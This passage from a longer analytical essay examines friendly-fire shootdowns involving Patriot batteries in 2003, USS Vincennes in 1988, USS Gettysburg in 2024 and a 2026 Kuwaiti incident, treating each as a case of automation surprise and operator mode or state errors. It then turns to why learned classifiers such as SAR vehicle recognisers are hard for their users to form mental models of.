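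The Army remained confident in Patriot. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, writes that Patriot's culture came to emphasise reacting quickly, engaging early and trusting the system without question. A series of operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified tracks, but operator training did not cover this, and crews continued to believe that the system would not confuse an aircraft with a missile.

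### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March local time (22 March GMT), the second of a pair of Tornados was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. It had just begun its descent when a Patriot missile hit it at about 17,900 feet, killing the pilot, Kevin Main, and the navigator, David Williams.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry. The battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on radar transmissions) coming straight towards them. An IFF query got no answer, and the crew launched a missile in what they took to be self-defence.

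The software's definition of an anti-radiation missile was very broad because it was meant to cover the many types available worldwide. A Tornado starting its descent met the definition. The board thought the criteria should have been much more specific to the known threat from Iraq.

A reply to the IFF query would have prevented the classification. Coalition aircraft in Iraq used two forms of IFF, encrypted Mode 4 and unencrypted Mode 1. The battery could send Mode 4 queries but did not have the Mode 1 codes. Ground crew had checked the Tornado's Mode 4 before take-off, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure that occurred without a cockpit warning. If the failure disabled both modes, the battery's lack of Mode 1 codes would have made no difference, but the board still judged that it made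 the accident more likely.

Robert Riggs, a Texas television reporter embedded with another Patriot battalion, recalls in *Blue On Blue* (2004) that soldiers first heard the two dead airmen were at fault, and that press reports then accused the airmen of leaving their IFF switched off. The board concluded that the navigator had not disabled it, deliberately or by accident. There was a procedure for aircraft with failed IFF, but the crew could have followed it only if they had known about the failure.

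The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it reached its battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The crew had no access to the wider picture of the airspace, which might have helped them recognise the track as a friendly aircraft with faulty IFF.

The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the rules of engagement allowed them to fire, and they had been trained to engage early. Their training had covered generic threats rather than false alarms.

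### Which mode was the Tornado battery in?

The Ministry of Defence's wording suggests that the Patriot battery was in semi-automatic mode. It describes a crew that had a minute to decide "whether to engage", could have delayed firing, and launched the missile. In automatic mode, the crew would have decided whether to stop the launch.

Other accounts appear to contradict this because "autonomous" is easy to read as "automatic". The British board used "autonomous" for a battery operating without proper links to its headquarters. Consistent with that usage, FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the battery was in "autonomous mode" because its communications equipment was missing. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* may have confused the two terms. It quotes an Army briefing that urged commanders to avoid "autonomous fire units", and presents this as advice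 against automatic operation.

There is better evidence that batteries generally used automatic mode during the campaign. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, described Patriot's operating protocol as "largely automatic". Hawley traces both shootdowns to the decision to use automatic mode. He also writes that, after the Tornado shootdown, commanders took a precaution that let the system "remain" in automatic mode.

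These accounts can be reconciled if a battery could treat different threats differently. Hawley describes the batteries in the F/A-18 case as in "tactical ballistic missile automatic mode", which suggests a setting that applied only to ballistic missiles. A battery with this setting would still have waited for its crew's approval before firing at an anti-radiation missile. This is an inference, since none of the accounts explicitly names the Tornado battery's mode, but it best fits the British description.

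The Tornado shootdown was not a mode error, whichever mode the system was in, because the crew intended to fire at the track and the system did so. They misidentified the track because the software had misclassified it and they had learned to trust the software.

### The F/A-18

Patriot crews already had reason to doubt their screens. In Kuwait before the invasion, Riggs saw the screens display missiles that did not exist and mark friendly aircraft as ballistic missiles. Once, a Raytheon employee threw open the door of the battalion's operations centre and shouted at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers told the news team that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. A battery in Jordan had also had trouble with false tracks, but according to an internal Army document, nobody told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

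Hawley writes that after the Tornado shootdown, batteries put their launchers on standby. The batteries stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Commanders apparently wanted a "second look" at each target before the system engaged it.

Just after midnight on 2 April, two F/A-18s were passing near Karbala, returning to the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk*. One Patriot battery reported an incoming missile to the battalion's command centre, which also designated the track as a missile. Seconds later another battery, nearer the front, reported it too. Riggs's sources said this battery's screens showed a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on the battery's own position. The track looked more credible than any of the false ones the soldiers had seen.

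The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes a summary by US Central Command, which ran the war, saying that these matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident". But the reports confirmed less than they seemed to, because they came from radars of the same type, which may have been subject to the same interference. The Royal Majesty's officers had a similar problem when two position estimates agreed because both had the same errors.

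The tactical director, an officer at the battalion's command centre, then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." By Hawley's account, he only wanted to prepare for an engagement. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the system was already tracking a target it had classified as one, so it fired two interceptors as soon as a launcher was available. The F/A-18's pilot, Nathan White, died before the soldiers knew they had hit an aircraft.

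| Engagement mode | Launchers | What the system does about a hostile missile track | Place in the F/A-18 shootdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | Standby | Cannot fire | The order would have been safe from here |
| Semi-automatic | Ready | Waits for an operator to authorise firing | What the tactical director intended |
| Automatic | Standby | Cannot fire until a launcher is ready | The actual situation before the order |
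| Automatic | Ready | Fires unless an operator stops it | What the order did |

The order was a mode error because it would have had the intended effect in semi-automatic mode. Hawley allows that the director may not have known the batteries were in automatic mode, or may have forgotten, under pressure, what returning the launchers to ready would do in that mode. A clear display of each battery's mode would have helped with the first problem but perhaps not the second. Hawley does not say whether the director had such a display.

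The standby precaution made this error much easier to commit. A launcher's status normally determines whether it can fire, while the engagement mode determines whether the operator or the system makes that decision. Commanders used standby to prevent firing, so the order to get ready became an order to fire whenever a hostile track was present. A state-machine comparison would probably have exposed the problem, but the units had improvised the precaution during a war, in the roughly ten days between the two shootdowns.

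### How good is the evidence for a mode error?

Central Command's summary gives a simpler account, in which the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. If that is literally true, there was no mode error, because the director got what he asked for. But the summary may describe only the order's effect, and Hawley calls the order "tantamount" to an order to engage. Riggs had published an account much like Hawley's ten months before the summary appeared. His sources said an officer ordered the launchers "up to operate" and that this set off an automated launch.

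In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley wrote that standby became standard practice in some units after the "fratricides", in the plural. If no unit had used standby until after the second shootdown, the mode error could not have happened as he describes. Riggs's account makes that unlikely, because a launcher that was already operating would not have needed to be brought up to operate. Hawley's wording in 2011 was probably imprecise.

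The evidence for what the director intended is weaker than the evidence for what he ordered. Riggs reported that none of the battalion's data recorders were working, which made an accurate reconstruction nearly impossible. Hawley's team read inquiry documents and interviewed people who knew about the events, but Hawley does not say how he knows what the director intended.

Investigators also left open why a missile track appeared. Central Command said that the operators mistook the aircraft for a missile but did not explain how. Hawley writes that the track was false and that the Army later attributed it to electromagnetic interference between radars. In his account, the interceptors searched for a nonexistent ballistic missile, and their seekers found the F/A-18 instead. Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist and longtime critic of Patriot, also suspected that batteries had picked up interfering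 signals from one another's radars. He told MIT Technology Review that the interceptors' homing must have been faulty as well, because they had made large course corrections to reach aircraft far from the expected path.

### The argument over blame

The Army's board of inquiry recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director. It objected more to his failure to terminate the engagement after the launch than to his order. The board thought he had enough evidence at the time to terminate it. Hawley calls this judgment an obvious case of hindsight bias, the tendency to judge a decision by information whose importance became clear only later.

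Evidence from another battery, about 100 miles to the south, favours the board. Its screens changed the symbol of the second F/A-18 from an unknown aircraft to a ballistic missile. According to Riggs's sources, the officers there had orders to launch, but they waited to examine the jet's flight data and did not fire. Operators could call up a display showing whether a track was moving as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft, so the system did hold the information that could have saved White.

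But the southern battery was farther from the supposed missile and had more time. At the battery near Karbala, the interceptors launched before anyone could check the data. If Hawley is right about the order, the director also had to realise that missiles he had not meant to fire were already in the air, work out that the target was false, and abort the engagement before they arrived. The surprise of the launch would have made it harder to do this quickly. Hawley's criticism is therefore persuasive, although the board's full reasoning is classified and may be stronger than the version he reports.

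The reprimand seems never to have been issued. A Central Command spokeswoman told The Washington Post in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted. Yet NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported, without giving details, that the investigation had found violations of standard launch procedures. That finding is hard to reconcile with Hawley's view that the crews in both shootdowns did what they had been trained to do.

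The Army board blamed training as well as individuals. Hawley quotes it as criticising training that emphasised "rote drills" over high-level judgement, and as concluding that Patriot was too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard". The board also criticised a "fascination with and blind faith in technology". These findings support Hawley's argument better than they support a reprimand, because a crew that has practised only routines is poorly prepared to doubt a convincing track.

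Hawley traces the shootdowns to decisions made years earlier. Designers automated whatever they could and left the rest to the operators, without working out what those tasks were or whether people could do them. The Army then assigned inexperienced soldiers to important positions and taught them to trust the system. Bainbridge had described the same pattern in industrial control rooms twenty years before the shootdowns.

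Hawley has a stake in this explanation because he warned the Army about automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. He reports that a member of the investigating team later told him the paper had predicted everything. Elsewhere he is more careful, writing that human-factors specialists are good at predicting what kinds of error will occur but very weak at predicting when or how many. Still, his warning shows that people could see the danger before 2003, so his account is not merely hindsight.

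The two inquiries into the Tornado also differ in emphasis. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failure of the aircraft's transponder, the device that answers IFF queries, and found that the crew had followed the rules and were not negligent. The British board agreed about the crew but listed the transponder failure as one of eight contributory factors. Five of the others concerned Patriot: its classification criteria, rules of engagement, firing doctrine and training, isolated operation, and IFF procedures. Caplin (2004), the minister who presented the findings to Parliament, said that no single cause was to blame.

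The British list is more useful for preventing another accident. Transponders will sometimes fail, and the American explanation does not address why a failed transponder was enough to get an aircraft shot down.

### Why friendly aircraft were at such risk

The Defense Science Board reviewed Patriot's performance across the whole campaign and judged missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, with eight clear successes and one probable success. The board also identified three shortfalls behind the friendly-fire incidents, but cautioned that the data were often insufficient to establish exact causes.

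Mode 4 IFF performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises. Air-defence systems did not share information well enough, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's software, displays and operating protocol suited a heavy missile attack, which its crews did not face in Iraq.

The board's figures help explain the third shortfall. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30-day campaign, compared with nine ballistic missiles. If the system had mistaken just one in 4,500 friendly flights for a missile, false missiles would have been as common as real ones. With some 60 Patriot units in the area, there could have been more than two million opportunities for a unit to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error was likely to occur. The same error rate would have been much less dangerous in a war with hundreds of missiles and few friendly aircraft.

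The board's public summary does not include the order to bring the launchers to ready, and a false track would have been dangerous even without a mode error. That there were few real missiles helps explain why a missile symbol was so often wrong. The mode error explains why the launchers fired when the director still wanted to decide whether to fire.

### Two engagements in eleven

US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements during the campaign, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. Hawley gives Patriot's fratricide rate as 18%, which is the share of engagements that were against friendly aircraft. The chance of a friendly aircraft being hit was much lower, at about one in 20,000 sorties, since two aircraft were hit in 41,000 sorties.

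The percentage also depends heavily on how many missiles Iraq fired. If Patriot had engaged 98 ballistic missiles instead of nine, the same two mistakes would have killed as many people but made up only 2% of its engagements.

The figure also excludes near misses. According to Riggs's sources, the day after White's death, the battery that had shot him down showed fifteen ballistic missiles on its screens at once and lost contact with its command centre. Its officers had authority to shoot but no longer trusted the system, so they did not fire. The tracks were probably friendly aircraft.

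The count leaves out a third incident because Patriot was the target. A US F-16 pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it, but nobody was hurt. Government Executive reported that the battery's crew had left it in automatic operation while they took cover, and that it had misidentified the F-16 as hostile. If so, nobody was at the controls to intervene while the system was targeting a friendly aircraft.

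### What changed afterwards

After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, withdrew the batteries' authority to fire without specific approval, even in self-defence. This protected friendly aircraft but left little time to stop a ballistic missile. Hawley writes that the restriction effectively took Patriot out of the fight. Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

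The Army later added a feature called Weapon Safe, which Armed Forces Journal describes as having the same effect as standby without its disadvantages. When it is on, operators must explicitly consent before the system engages a track. An order to ready the launchers, like the one the tactical director gave, should therefore no longer lead to an automatic engagement.

It would have done less for the Tornado, because the Patriot crew appears to have consented to that launch. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) counts a decision as human control only if it results from conscious problem solving, and not from simply accepting the system's recommendation. A crew with one minute, a missile symbol on the screen and orders to trust it could press the button, as Weapon Safe requires, without meeting that standard.

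Other changes addressed the information available to the crew. The U.S. Army (2004) announced hardware and software changes, new tactics, and satellite radio links for battalion command centres. The head of RAF Strike Command, who reviewed the British inquiry, recommended that every aircraft test its IFF with a controller after take-off and that the Tornado's cockpit warning respond to every kind of IFF failure, either of which might have alerted Main and Williams.

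Training changed less. Instructors added incidents like those of 2003 and taught operators to question the system's classifications, but Hawley found that courses did not become much longer and that the Army still moved soldiers to other jobs before they became proficient. The Defense Science Board had asked for exercises with "unbriefed surprises". Years later, the Pentagon's chief of operational testing, Michael Gilmore, reported that Patriot had become so complex that it required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. According to Hawley, incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, particularly when operators faced unscripted events they had not trained for.

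## Misread sensor and identification states on USS Vincennes and USS Gettysburg

In Hawley's account, the Patriot officer who ordered the launchers to ready was mistaken about the engagement mode or about what it would do. An operator who knows the engagement mode can still misread the state of a sensor, data link or identification function. A data link may be up or down, and an IFF receiver may be receiving signals from the aircraft the operator is trying to identify or from a different part of the sky. An operator who is wrong about one of these states can draw a false conclusion from the display and then deliberately give an order to fire.

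Crews on two US Navy cruisers misread sensor and identification states, and both captains chose to fire. In July 1988, USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner near the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. In December 2024, USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy fighter over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another.

### How Aegis builds a track, and when it may fire

Both ships used Aegis, a combat system that connects a ship's radar, computers, displays and weapons. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) describes how it worked on Vincennes:

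1. As in Patriot, the computers open a track for each object that the radar detects. Each track gets a four-digit number.
2. The ship sends IFF queries, and the computers attach any replies to the track. Any aircraft can reply in Mode III, but Mode II is a military mode.
3. A radio data link called Link 11 shares tracks between ships. If two ships have given the same aircraft different numbers, the system keeps one number and drops the other.
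4. Operators assign an identity, such as "unknown assumed enemy". Aegis could not recognise types of aircraft by itself.
5. Four large screens show the captain and senior officers where each track is and how it is moving, but not its altitude. To read that, an operator has to "hook" (select) the track and look at the figures on their own console.

Crews also set rules in advance, which the Navy calls doctrine. The rules determine which tracks the system queries, which it labels as hostile and when it sounds an alert. One rule on Vincennes labelled unidentified tracks as assumed enemies if they were above 55,000 feet and moving at 1,150 to 2,200 knots.

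Other settings controlled the weapons. One of the ship's close-in guns was in an automatic anti-aircraft mode, but "hold fire" was on. Firing the long-range missiles took several human actions. The captain, Will Rogers, had reserved authority to release weapons for himself and one other officer. After he turned the firing key, the crew still had to select the missile, assign a radar to guide it and press a button to authorise firing.

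An operator, not an automatic rule, labeled the airliner hostile, following regional orders to treat every track coming out of Iran as "unknown assumed enemy". General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, had this guidance corrected afterwards.

### What the Vincennes crew got wrong

Iran Air flight 655 took off for Dubai on 3 July from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civil and military aircraft shared. Vincennes was 47 nautical miles away, in a gun battle with Iranian small boats. Its missiles hit the Airbus about seven minutes after takeoff.

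The ship's data tapes show that Aegis tracked the aircraft correctly. The aircraft was inside its assigned airway, climbed throughout the flight and replied only in Mode III. The inquiry concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on this information alone.

The track number may have been one source of confusion. Vincennes first reported the airliner over Link 11 as track 4474. The frigate USS Sides then reported it as 4131, and Vincennes's computers correctly kept 4131 and dropped 4474. About three minutes later, the British destroyer HMS Manchester joined the link and used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away. Anyone on Vincennes who looked up the old number would then have seen a different aircraft's altitude and speed.

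There is little evidence that the old track number, 4474, misled anyone. One operator did select it for five seconds, when the aircraft with that number was flying at 448 knots. Some of the crew later remembered the airliner at 445 or 450 knots, although the tapes put it at no more than about 385, which suggests a possible mix-up. But the petty officer whose altitude reports reached the captain remembered the change of number, and the inquiry's timeline does not connect the lookup with any report. The inquiry ruled out a "track crossover" because 4131 had never belonged to two aircraft at once, though this doesn't quite exclude a person using the old number.

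The IFF reading misled the crew. The identification supervisor had a separate panel that displayed IFF replies from a limited area, called the range gate. When he hooked (selected) the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, the gate covered the airfield. The gate did not follow the airliner's symbol towards the ship, because he had to move it by hand. He left the airliner hooked for almost 90 seconds. At some point the panel showed a Mode II reply with the code 1100, which US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and he announced a possible F-14.

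The reply may well have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, as atmospheric conditions that day could carry radio signals unusually far. Investigators inferred this source from the operator's actions on the tapes and could not identify the aircraft. The main computer, which matches replies to tracks, never held a Mode II reply for the airliner. The petty officer queried the airliner again and got only a Mode III reply, but the F-14 label stayed.

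The gate's position worked much like a mode, because the same reading meant one thing when the gate was on the hooked aircraft and another when it was still on the airfield.

The altitude error came later. Altitude reports to the captain were correct until the airliner was about 15 miles away, when the same petty officer, who coordinated tactical information, began to report that it was descending. The aircraft was climbing through about 12,000 feet, and his console would have shown this. The U.S. Department of Defense estimated that 20 to 30 seconds passed between his first report of a descent and the decision to fire.

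Investigators never settled why he said it. He may have called out only the range, which others took for altitude, or he may have swapped the two figures. Either mistake would have been easy to make because, when the airliner was 12 miles away, it was at 12,370 feet. Its range in miles and its altitude in thousands of feet were almost the same number, but the range was falling.

Several others also remembered a descent, some of them to 7,800 feet. The airliner did pass through that height, but about 33 seconds after the first missile hit it. Their memories are therefore poor evidence of what they saw before the launch. The tapes only partly make up for this, because they did not record what the captain and his closest advisers did at their consoles.

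The mistaken version reached the public. The Los Angeles Times article *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, initially described the aircraft as diving, outside its usual corridor and flying at more than 500 mph.

### Display design, stress and expectation

The inquiry gives evidence of both a design problem and a human one. The large screens did not show altitude, and the consoles showed it as a number, with no simple indication of whether it was rising. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, recommended adding an option to show altitude on the large screens and a setting to make the IFF gate follow the hooked track. Crowe wanted the screens to show "ascending" or "descending".

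Conditions in the ship's combat information centre were also bad. One of the two main guns jammed, and the ship turned so hard at 30 knots that books and equipment fell off desks. The ship had not been in combat before that day, and Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. The crew also had reasons to expect an attack. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, intelligence reports had warned of trouble around the 4 July holiday, and an Iraqi aircraft had hit the frigate USS Stark the year before.

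Two Navy medical specialists suggested that the petty officer had experienced "scenario fulfillment", in which a person convinced of what is happening unconsciously distorts new information to fit. This is plausible, but almost any error in the expected direction would count as evidence for it. Dekker and Hollnagel later made the same objection to complacency as an explanation. The specialists also arrived only after the hearings had closed.

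USS Sides, about 18 miles away, tracked the same aircraft, and its captain judged that it was not a threat. He noted an altitude of 11,000 feet, no radar emissions typical of a fighter, and a course that would not bring the aircraft close to his ship. One of his operators took the aircraft for a pilgrimage flight. But Sides was not in the gun battle and had different equipment, so comparing it with Vincennes can't separate the effects of stress from those of display design.

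The two errors probably have different main causes. The IFF panel could have misled even a calm operator, because the reply did not show where it came from. The altitude error is harder to blame on the display, since the correct figure was available on several consoles. Rogers's chief adviser on air defence could have checked it himself, but he later told investigators, "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". An arrow on the large screen would still have made the mistake easier to catch.

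It is also unclear how much either error mattered. Crist thought the final report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought Rogers would probably have fired anyway, because an unidentified aircraft from a partly military airfield was flying straight at his ship and ignoring warnings. Rogers had permission to fire at 20 miles and chose to wait, which gives Crist's view some support. But by the time he fired, the aircraft was also much closer and he had little time left.

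Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci responded to both explanations by promising display changes and psychological testing for Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

### Gettysburg: a missing reply

In December 2024, Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the group of ships around the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. American Homefront Project (2025) reported that Gettysburg had the latest version of Aegis. The group was fighting the Houthis, a Yemeni armed movement that was attacking ships with missiles and drones.

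In the early hours of 22 December local time, F/A-18F Super Hornets were returning to the carrier. Gettysburg's crew mistook two of them for anti-ship cruise missiles and fired an interceptor at each. The two airmen in the first jet ejected just before the interceptor hit. The second interceptor passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target. The crew also tracked a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it.

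IFF and Link 16 should both have identified the jets as friendly. Link 16 is a data link over which each aircraft automatically sends its position and identity, according to Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*.

Both had been unreliable for weeks. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the Navy investigation's list of IFF faults, which included outdated replies on the display, missing replies, and replies that did not match the shared radar picture. Air Force Times reports that Link 16 was also down for about three hours that evening and came back a little over two hours before the shots.

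The sailors on watch did not know IFF was not working. The two jets were labeled "unknown" instead of "friendly", and observers on the ship believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. Investigators blamed distractions and an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working properly.

This belief affects how an operator interprets a missing reply. In an invented example, a working IFF system gets replies from 98% of friendly aircraft and never from a missile. A missile is then 50 times as likely as a friendly aircraft to give no reply. If a fault blocks half of the friendly replies, it is only about twice as likely. An operator who doesn't know about the fault treats a missing reply as nearly conclusive evidence of a missile, when it is only weak evidence.

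The false belief arose even though the faults were known. Several watchstanders told investigators that IFF failed frequently, and CAPSS (2026) writes that the ship deployed with known problems in IFF, Link 16 and its radar-sharing network. According to TWZ, sailors had not properly reported the failures up the chain of command. But an operator can know that a system often fails without knowing that it has failed now. Degani was in a similar position with his cruise control.

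Neither TWZ nor Air Force Times reports whether any display warned of the IFF fault at the time. If one did, the problem was partly one of attention, as with the small letters on the Royal Majesty's GPS receiver. Otherwise, even an attentive crew would have needed another way to discover the fault.

Other failures made it harder to notice the mistake. Gettysburg had reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and a radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its radar. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group and had not helped plan that day's strikes. After the first shot, someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the carrier group's watch did not order a halt for almost five minutes.

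In TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*, a US official says that the group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones around that time. The crew therefore had good reason to expect a missile, which made a working way to recognise friendly aircraft more important.

### Software faults and the captain's responsibility

The IFF problem extended beyond Gettysburg. A Navy officer who briefed reporters when the investigation came out in December 2025 said the fault in how IFF worked with other systems was "across the board" and "not just a cruiser issue". Another said the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown on correcting Aegis deficiencies. That figure covers Aegis deficiencies in general, not IFF alone. The first officer said the software repairs were still under way and listed 15 training initiatives.

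The investigators still held Gettysburg's captain responsible. They found his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" and preventable "by action at multiple levels", according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). They also found that people across the carrier group had enough information and time to prevent the incident, and that the admiral in command should have stopped the second shot.

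These findings are compatible with a false belief about IFF. The investigators thought the captain could have understood the equipment's condition and compensated for it, and the recent outages gave him good reason to doubt a missing reply. But a captain depends on his crew to tell him what is broken, and this crew did not know. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, accepted some of the blame, writing that he had failed to assess the combined risk from the group's equipment and its lack of proficiency.

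The Navy's public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), attributes the shootdown to a lack of joint training, backup and cohesion. It does not mention IFF or Link 16, or that the crew was wrong about its own equipment.

The captain, Justin Hodges, left his post in January 2025. Air Force Times says the Navy relieved him, while Station HYPO describes an ordinary change of command that took place before the investigation finished. The Navy has not said what disciplinary action it took against anyone.

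### When is friendly fire an automation surprise?

Friendly fire nearly always surprises somebody, so the outcome alone can't show that there was an automation surprise. Three questions help to classify a case:

1. What did the automation do, or fail to do? Recordings and equipment logs are the best evidence.
2. What did the operator believe it was doing? The evidence has to be something other than the shootdown itself, such as a voice recording, a setting the operator chose or an interview.
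3. Would the operator probably have held fire if they had known the truth?

If the answers to the first two questions differ, there was an automation surprise. The answer to the third shows whether the surprise contributed to the shootdown. Whether the equipment was broken is a separate matter that affects the remedy. Even if the surprise contributed, it does not necessarily excuse anyone.

| Case | What the automation did | What the operator believed | Would the truth have prevented the shot? | Automation surprise? |
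|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, IFF reading | Showed a reply from the airfield | The reply came from the airliner | Uncertain | Yes, but its importance is unclear |
| Vincennes, altitude | Showed the correct altitude | The aircraft was descending | Possibly | No, the crew misread or misreported it |
| Gettysburg | IFF was failing | IFF and Link 16 were working | Probably | Yes, together with an equipment failure |
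| Kuwait, 2026 | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not enough evidence |

On 2 March 2026, the third day of a US war against Iran, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three US F-15E fighters. All six crew members survived. US Central Command blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses", which could suggest a ground battery, but a day later Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that investigators suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter, citing people familiar with the incident. Central Command was still investigating then.

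A former US fighter pilot told the magazine that a pilot should first query an unknown aircraft's IFF and then, if it gets no friendly reply, identify the aircraft visually. He inferred from the crews' survival that the missiles were probably heat-seeking and came from behind. If he is right, the attacker may have been close enough to see the F-15s, which would make visual misidentification more likely. But the magazine could not establish whether the F-15s had their IFF switched on, and it did not report what the Kuwaiti pilot saw or believed.

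The F-15s' transponder records, the Kuwaiti fighter's IFF display and an interview with its pilot could show whether the incident involved an automation surprise. If the pilot sent a query and relied on the lack of a reply because he did not know his equipment had failed, the case would resemble Gettysburg. If he never sent a query, or fired despite a friendly reply, the incident would be friendly fire without an automation surprise.

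## Why learned behaviour is harder to form a mental model of

From Degani's cruise control to Patriot, the automation followed rules that engineers had written. Boeing left MCAS out of its manuals but could have described it in a page or two. After the Tornado shootdown, the board of inquiry could read Patriot's definition of an anti-radiation missile and see what was wrong with it.

A learned component is a part of a system that engineers fit to data instead of programming with explicit rules. Many are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic with many adjustable values. During training, a program changes these values until the outputs match a set of examples closely enough. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from Airbus, Thales and other organisations, states that a learned component's behaviour is essentially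 determined by data, whereas a conventional component's is determined by instructions.

A trained network usually gives the same output whenever it gets exactly the same input. Its behaviour is still hard to predict, because nobody has a list of the situations it treats alike.

### Listed modes and unnamed regions

*The dynamics of belief* (Beggs and Tucker, 2022) defines a mode as a component of a system that has its own objectives, data and algorithms, and a way of deciding when to hand over to another mode. Because a designer chose all of these, a manual can describe them and a display can show how close the system is to changing modes. In a simple case, the Boeing 737-300's autothrottle releases the thrust levers at 64 knots and changes its label.

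A learned component can also behave differently in different parts of its input range, but these regions are by-products of training.

| | Mode of a rule-based system | Region of a learned component's inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | An engineer designed it for a purpose | Training produced it |
| Boundary | A written condition, such as 64 knots | A combination of many input values that nobody wrote down |
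| Name and label | The designer can supply both | Neither, until someone discovers the region |
| Effect of an update | Engineers can list what they changed | Retraining can move any boundary |

For an operator, the most important of these boundaries is the error boundary, which separates the inputs the component handles correctly from those it gets wrong. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) describes a deliberate, small-scale version of the problem, in which simulated cars changed how they drove when a hidden condition became true. The experimenters knew that condition, but in other learned systems it may be unknown even to the developers.

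### Clues in the background

People form a mental model of a classifier partly by assuming that it uses the features they would use. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested this assumption on synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images of the ground. Modern networks correctly identify about 99% of the images in the usual test set, MSTAR, which has ten types of military vehicle. Shaya blanked out the middle of every image, which removed the vehicle and left a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. A network trained only on these frames still identified the correct vehicle type 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

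This shows that the background contains clues, and a second test, on 40 types of civilian vehicle, suggests that networks given the whole image use them. Networks trained on whole images from two simple scenes were 96.8% accurate on other images from those scenes, but only 22.8% accurate in three new, more cluttered scenes. Networks trained on the vehicle alone were 30.8% accurate in the new scenes, so the background had led the first group of networks to wrong answers.

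An analyst who had watched the classifier succeed with trucks in one place would expect it to recognise the same trucks in a factory yard, and could not tell from its overall score that it might fail there. Shaya also tested SARATR-X, a network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images. It matched the first network's 99.1% on whole MSTAR images but scored higher on the background alone, at 79.2%. So two classifiers with the same overall score can depend on different information in the images.

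This evidence comes from one preprint, with one way of training each network. But researchers have reported the background clues in MSTAR since 2004, and Shaya got the same pattern with every random starting point.

### Unfamiliar inputs

Radar images also change with the angle at which the radar looks down. Shaya kept the amount of training data constant and varied the angles it came from. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Adding training angles did not help when the total number of images stayed the same.

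The most misleading case was a training set with a few gaps. Thirty of the 40 vehicle types had training images at the test angle, and the other ten had images only from an angle 45 degrees away. The network was 68.6% accurate on the thirty, which might satisfy someone checking its work. On the other ten it was 9.0% accurate, worse than the 22.4% it achieved when no vehicle type had training images at the test angle. It misidentified 89.5% of the images of those ten types as one of the thirty.

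Shaya suggests that the network had learned to treat the angle itself as a clue that the vehicle was one of the thirty. A user could hardly guess this, because it depends on which photographs were missing from a collection the user has never seen. The experiment used only 230 training images per vehicle, so the percentages may not carry over to a working system.

### Small changes with large effects

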